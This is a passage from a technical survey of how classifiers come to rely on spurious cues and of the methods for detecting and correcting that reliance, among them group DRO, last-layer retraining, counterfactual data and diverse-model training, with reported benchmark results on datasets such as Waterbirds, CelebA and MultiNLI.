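4. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls enough, the method concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.

On MultiNLI, the sentence-comparison task, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. They included negation and words shared by both sentences, which researchers already knew about. The edits showed that BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa, a related model, on six. Neither relied on a pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, though that pattern was very strongly associated with one label. A pattern's correlation with a label therefore doesn't show that a model uses the pattern.

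The method also gave a negative result where one made sense. In film reviews, some words, such as those of praise, go with positive labels because they are part of what the classifier should detect. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 such patterns. Removing them while keeping the review's overall opinion changed the average probability by less than one percentage point.

The edits are imperfect. The right answer stayed the same in 94 of the 100 edits checked. An edit can also change properties of the text besides the pattern. When several patterns occur together, the method usually removes them all, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of any one of them.

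The search can also miss cues. On CivilComments, where mentions of demographic groups can mislead a classifier, it found patterns for six of the eight groups in an existing list but none for "male" or "female". It can't detect topic or style if no simple piece of code captures them. In one set of human preferences between AI answers, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the data may have contained no surface cues, or only cues that their patterns couldn't express.

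### Disagreement between models

People can compare several models trained on the same data without first naming a cue. If the models disagree about a new input, the training data probably didn't determine its label, and a person can then examine that input.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) tested whether agreement between models, among other measures, could predict accuracy on new, unlabeled data. For agreement, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.68 and 0.92 on individual categories from a collection of photographs and artwork, which had no strong spurious correlation. But current prediction methods failed on datasets in which rare groups went against a strong spurious correlation.

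A likely reason is that a strong cue leads all the models to the same wrong rule, and comparing them can't reveal a mistake they all share.

### Predicting behaviour from a model's internals

Researchers can also look for signs of a rule inside the model. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small transformers that learned to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equally many opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The training data contained no strings like "())(", which passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule.

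All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but the share of the new kind that they rejected varied widely. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data sometimes changed that share by more than 90 percentage points.

Li and colleagues used only ordinary strings to look for evidence of the nesting rule in the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much weight each token gets. Some heads consistently separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. However, only 68% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had such a head.

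They then compared ways of predicting which models in a held-out group followed the nesting rule. The table shows the predictions' scores on the scale used for the X-ray models.

| Information used | Models with familiar settings | Models with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Depth, width and strength of regularisation | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If researchers had already tested similar models, the training settings predicted which rule a model had learned better than its internals did. The internals were the better predictor when the combination of depth and regularisation was new, though predictions were then less accurate. Li and colleagues found a similar but weaker relation in 79 models that turned statements into questions, where attention to the main verb's auxiliary predicted whether a model had learned the grammatical rule.

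A feature of a model can predict which rule it has learned without helping it apply that rule. When Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, models with one type of these heads rejected fewer badly nested strings, as expected. Models with the other type rejected more, so those heads had been interfering with the nesting rule. The same change reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average. Checking only ordinary accuracy after disabling a component can therefore badly underestimate the component's effect on unusual inputs.

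Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 18 followed a third rule on the new strings, judging them by their first bracket alone. They can't have used that rule on ordinary strings, where it would be right only about 75% of the time. Li and colleagues found this group by comparing the models' answers on the new strings. They also searched the attention heads for signs of nesting, but that search could not have identified a rule that nobody had proposed.

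The method also depended on having hundreds of small models with known behaviour. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that inspection could become a useful form of testing, but that many current methods are too unreliable. The same internal feature can affect several behaviours, and changing it can have different effects on similar inputs.

They also describe how an interpretation can be underspecified. Suppose that in a translation model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people and makes the model choose masculine words could represent either "doctor" or "man". The model is using profession to guess gender if the neuron represents "doctor", but expressing the gender it was given if the neuron represents "man". Inspecting the neuron on more data of the same kind can't show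 which interpretation is right, but inspecting it on a sentence about a female doctor could.

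## What makes training choose the intended rule?

Developers can also add sentences about female doctors to the training data. Enough of these would stop a model from treating "doctor" and "man" as the same thing. Other ways to favour the intended rule are to use knowledge about groups of cases, choose among several models, or limit what a model can learn.

### Examples that separate the rules

Suppose again that a spurious rule takes 15 bits to describe and the intended rule takes 20. If one of 1,000 training examples contradicts the spurious rule, a model can keep that rule only by storing the exception, and identifying one example among 1,000 takes about 10 bits. The spurious rule and its exception then take about 25 bits together, so a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits the data switches to the intended rule after a single exception. If the intended rule took 200 bits, the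 learner would switch after about 19 exceptions.

A few exceptions help less than this calculation implies, because large networks can memorise them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the same network on three versions of Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when every training bird had its usual background, 73.8% when 5% were exceptions, and 91.9% when half were.

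If exceptions are scarce, a language model can write more of them. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, did this for SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether the first sentence makes the second true, false or neither. A small model that was given only the second sentence got 61.6% right, while guessing would give about 33%.

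To find the phrases responsible, Román Jaimes scored each pair of neighbouring words by

ln(count) × ln(P(label | phrase) / P(label)),

where the count is how often the phrase appears with the label. "Nobody is" appeared 1,784 times, always in a false sentence, and scored 8.3. GPT-5 mini then made small edits to first sentences to change the right answer while the second sentence stayed the same. For "The boys are outside", for example, it moved the boys' trampoline indoors. Two language models had to approve each edit. Among the resulting test pairs, "nobody is" went with "false" only half the time.

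The main measure was how often a model got both the original and the edited version right. Fine-tuning on 14,631 originals and their edited versions raised this from 63.5% to 81.0%, but accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. When an equal number of ordinary examples, freshly selected in each round of training, was mixed in, the model again reached 81.0%, and its ordinary SNLI accuracy fell only to 88.4%. The reported accuracies imply that the model got exactly one version right in about 36% of cases before fine-tuning and 19% afterwards, so it still often failed to respond to the edit.

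Nobody had to name the phrases in advance, but the score favours common ones. A phrase that appears five times, always with the same label, scores under 1.8. The test examples also contained phrases chosen by the same score, so the results don't show whether the model improved on rarer cues or on cues that aren't phrases.

Added examples can also overcorrect. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds ties, which are comparisons where neither answer is better, to the data that teach a model people's preferences. A badly chosen set of ties can make the model rely on an unintended cue in the opposite direction, which looks like an improvement on a test that reverses the cue. The paper therefore also tests models with the cue removed, where relying on it in either direction only adds noise.

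### Training on the worst group

If developers know which groups matter, they can change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of max over groups g of (average loss of θ on group g).

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on a common group and 0.9 on a group that makes up 1% of the data, while another has losses of 0.2 and 0.3. Ordinary training minimizes average loss, so it selects the first model, which averages 0.108 against the second's 0.201. Group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss, so it selects the second model, whose worst loss is 0.3 rather than 0.9. Group DRO resembles the regret-based training of maze agents, except that people define the groups beforehand.

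Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that this often fails in large networks. As with reweighting, once a network fits every training example, it has almost no loss left to reduce on any group. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new examples.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, group DRO |
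|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Stopping early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the usual regularisation, all these models fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Group DRO then made little difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. It helped on Waterbirds, but the argument about zero loss doesn't explain that improvement.

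The strong penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one and stopped the networks from fitting every training example. Ordinary training then fitted the rare groups poorly. On Waterbirds, it classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training photographs correctly, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. The penalty also brought accuracy on new examples closer to training accuracy, so Group DRO kept most of its advantage on new examples.

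The smallest group still had a gap of 15.4 percentage points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that developers tune. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the 56 water birds on land as for the 3,498 land birds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group.

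Group DRO gives no guarantee for a group that nobody labelled. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that there is always some group such that, if it is left out, either ordinary training already solves the Group DRO problem on the remaining groups, or some solution to that problem does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does. With two groups, this follows because ordinary training minimizes the weighted average of the two losses, so a model that does better on the remaining group must do worse on the omitted one.

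In practice, knowing about only some of the groups can still help. On CivilComments, Gourabathina and colleagues gave each method labels for one demographic group at a time and measured the worst accuracy over all groups. Group DRO scored between 62.9% and 66.7%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training. Retraining the classifier on balanced classes, using the group labels only for tuning, scored between 61.5% and 63.1%. Much of the gain may therefore depend little on which group the developer knows about.

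### Retraining only the last layer

A classification network turns an input into a list of features, and its last layer then computes a weighted sum of those features for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues asked which of these two steps causes networks to rely on spurious cues.

"Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" reports tests of a network trained on Waterbirds images in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. The network's worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% on the original test images to 94% on birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. It had features for recognising the birds, but gave the background too much weight. ImageNet pretraining may have supplied many of those features, since every network in this experiment started from it.

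Networks without pretraining gave similar results, with one exception. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' experiments with images that join a simple digit to a harder picture, both of which predict the label. Even when networks relied entirely on the digit, a new classifier trained on their features could usually recover the harder picture. The exception was when the harder pictures were cars and trucks and the digit matched every training label, where the classifier did much worse. When 1% of the digits were wrong, recovery was nearly as good as possible even for cars and trucks.

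This suggests a remedy that takes little compute, which is to keep the features and retrain only the last layer from scratch on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues report. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
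|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| JTT | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out set only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as group DRO while using far fewer group labels, though it lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.3% to 91.3%. Retraining on held-out examples worked much better than reusing training examples, probably because the network had already memorised exceptions in the training set. Discarding majority data before training, the approach that worked on CelebA earlier, reached 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA.

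Retraining only the last layer isn't always enough to make a network follow the intended rule. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. A normally trained one followed shape in only 21.4% of such images. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%.

The network may already contain features that are useful for an unforeseen group, but a new last layer will learn to use them only if fitting the balanced set happens to require them.

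### Finding the groups automatically

Methods that don't use group labels need another way to tell which examples are exceptions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares what several of them require. JTT uses a first model's mistakes. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model and assumes that the spurious cue is easier to learn than the core feature. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every data source. It requires the cue's link with the label to vary between sources, but the cue doesn't have to be labelled or easy to learn.

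Many of these methods still use group labels for tuning, and JTT seems to depend on them heavily. When Gourabathina and colleagues ran JTT without group labels, it scored 71.2% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 48.3% in CelebA, compared with 69.1% and 57.6% for ordinary training. The higher JTT scores in the table come from a different implementation, so the comparison is inexact, but the drop is large enough to matter.

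*AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to assign training examples to groups so that the worst group's loss is as high as possible. The classifier then learns to reduce that loss. Because a large classifier may make no mistakes on its own training data, the second network also uses predictions from classifiers that weren't trained on the example it is assigning.

AGRO improved accuracy on known worst groups by an average of 8% over earlier group-finding methods. People who examined its groups also found cues that researchers hadn't described before, such as a link in CelebA between hats or sunglasses and non-blond hair. AGRO therefore helps with unforeseen groups, provided the training data contain enough of their members to form a pattern, since a single cow on a beach would be hard to distinguish from a mislabelled camel.

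### Models trained to use different features

Instead of guessing which feature is spurious, developers can train several models that each use a different one. Teney and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to ordinary training. For each input, they calculate every model's gradient, which shows how its output would respond to small changes in each part of the input. The penalty for two models is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients,

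cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)).

For linear models, the gradient is the list of weights. If one model uses only shape and the other uses only background, the penalty is 0. If one model weights shape and background 3 to 1 and the other weights them 1 to 3, their gradients have a cosine of 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36.

With images, the models can easily keep this penalty low by each relying on a different few pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that keeps the gradients close to the ways natural images vary. They learn those variations from unlabelled images, ideally including the unusual kinds that the models will later be used on.

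They tested this on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the training label perfectly. A model trained the ordinary way used only the picture of a handwritten digit, and did no better than chance when another picture determined the answer. With both penalties, training just eight models produced a good one for each picture. After the models were trained further and their features combined, the best ones averaged 85.4% across the four tests, almost matching the 85.5% from training directly on the right picture. The unlabelled images covered every combination of the four pictures, which is more than a developer would usually have.

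The method also helped on Camelyon17, the tumour images from several hospitals. A new classifier trained in the ordinary way on features from an already trained network reached 68.4% accuracy at the test hospital. The best of 12 classifiers trained to differ from one another reached 81.6%.

These figures apply only if someone can identify the best model. Accuracy on the training hospitals didn't show which model that was, and the best classifier for one new hospital was usually not the best for another. But a small labelled sample from the new hospital was enough. Accuracy on 1% of its images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. Developers could also choose a model by inspecting the features each one uses, or by applying knowledge of the task. For an unforeseen case, the set of models may well include one that gets it right, but developers have no labelled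 sample to identify that model.

### Averaging and abstaining

Averaging several models reduces errors that differ between them. If five models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 5.8% of the time. But a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the models share. If 60% of copies learn the word-order rule for forming questions, a majority vote among many copies will usually choose it. Simple averaging also failed completely on Teney and colleagues' collages.

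Haghighat and colleagues propose one correction for pairs of models that disagree and another that can fix a mistake the models share. For the second, they compare each model's predictions on the most similar held-out cases with the labels, and adjust its prediction for the new case if most of the errors are in the same direction. An unforeseen rare case is unlikely to have enough similar held-out cases for this to work.

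Another of their methods could harm rare cases. It changes a training label when the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it, on the assumption that the label is an outlier. If the models classify animals by background and haven't memorised a particular cow on sand, this method would relabel the cow "camel".

A system can avoid choosing between rules by abstaining when models that use different rules give different answers. If one model identifies cows by shape and another by background, the system will pass every image of a cow on sand to a person, even if its designers never thought of beaches.

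But models that rely on different features can also disagree about ordinary inputs. In the collages, a model that used only the car or truck would be right about 68% of the time, and one that used only the digit would be right almost always. They would disagree on at least 31% of ordinary collages, so a system that abstained whenever they disagreed would be of little use.

### Limiting what training can change

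Some methods restrict the model itself. Removing misleading context from the input, as in the arithmetic experiments, requires knowing what to remove. Gourabathina and colleagues instead limit how much a correction can change an already trained classifier, and their method needs no group labels. It works as follows:

1. The trained network makes predictions for held-out examples. Each example gets a weight proportional to e^(γ(1−p)), where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. With γ = 5, an example with p = 10% counts about 70 times as much as one with p = 95%.
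2. The method finds the few directions in the network's features along which the weighted examples vary most.
3. It trains a correction to the last layer that can use only those directions, and leaves everything else unchanged.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds, from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA, and from 41.7% to 75.3% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The gain was only 3.3 points on MultiNLI, and average accuracy on CheXpert fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. The method had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two.

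Restricting what the correction can change seems to matter. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the correction change the whole last layer, worst-group accuracy was 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on CheXpert. In simulations where each of K rare groups needed its own direction, the correction worked fully only when it could use at least K directions.

This method is among the better ones described here for groups that nobody labelled, but it works only if those groups appear in the held-out data and the network gives their correct answers low probability. The network also gives low probability to the labels of mislabelled examples. The method can't supply a feature that the network never learned.

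*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) introduces a method meant to make the network learn features other than the simple ones. A small extra network learns to predict the label from an early layer, where simple features are available. At intervals, training changes the early layers so that the extra network gives every label equal probability. This removes the simple features, so the later layers have to use other features. In tests on images that each joined a digit and a photograph, the method made information about the photograph easier to recover from the later layers.

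The sieve improved accuracy by 3.2% relative to earlier methods on photographs of human activities in unusual settings, and by about 11% on photographs chosen because ImageNet models misclassify them. It doesn't require anyone to identify the spurious cue beforehand. But the simple feature is sometimes the right one, so Tiwari and Shenoy use error on a validation set to decide how much to remove. If that set contains no exceptions to a spurious cue, the cue will predict its labels well, and tuning may leave it in place.

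### When ordinary training does as well

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training under identical conditions. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, each with several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each test used a source held back from training. With a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning, ordinary training beat the best published results they compared it with, and no specialised method beat its average accuracy by more than one point.

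The choice of the final model from each method's training runs mattered more. The table compares three ways to choose that model. The last two columns cover the coloured digits, where the cue reverses in one source.

| Data used to choose the model | Ordinary training, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
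| Held-out examples from the training sources | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training source held out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test source | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM clearly helped on the coloured digits, but only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the model using labelled examples from the test source. They conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose the final model. Most of the other datasets have no cue known to reverse, so Salaudeen and colleagues' objection to such benchmarks applies to the near-tie in overall averages.

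Later comparisons show larger differences in harder tests. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods and found that they helped with some kinds of shift between groups but not others. Improving worst-group accuracy could also lower other measures, such as how often a model's positive predictions are right in the worst case. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) reports gains over ordinary training of 1 to 3 percentage points when the test data resembled the training data, and of 3% to about 10% on handwritten digits where the link between digit and writing style was reversed.

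Large pretrained models leave less room for improvement on some older tests. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave models information about the source of each image. This usually helped on a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but the gain was marginal or disappeared for the largest models.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) compared ways of fine-tuning CLIP on 33 datasets. The methods performed alike on data similar to what CLIP had already learned, but the paper's own method did significantly better on less familiar data. According to the paper, the web-scale data used for pretraining may already contain images like those in the tests, in which case a high score doesn't show how a model would perform on kinds of images absent from its training data.
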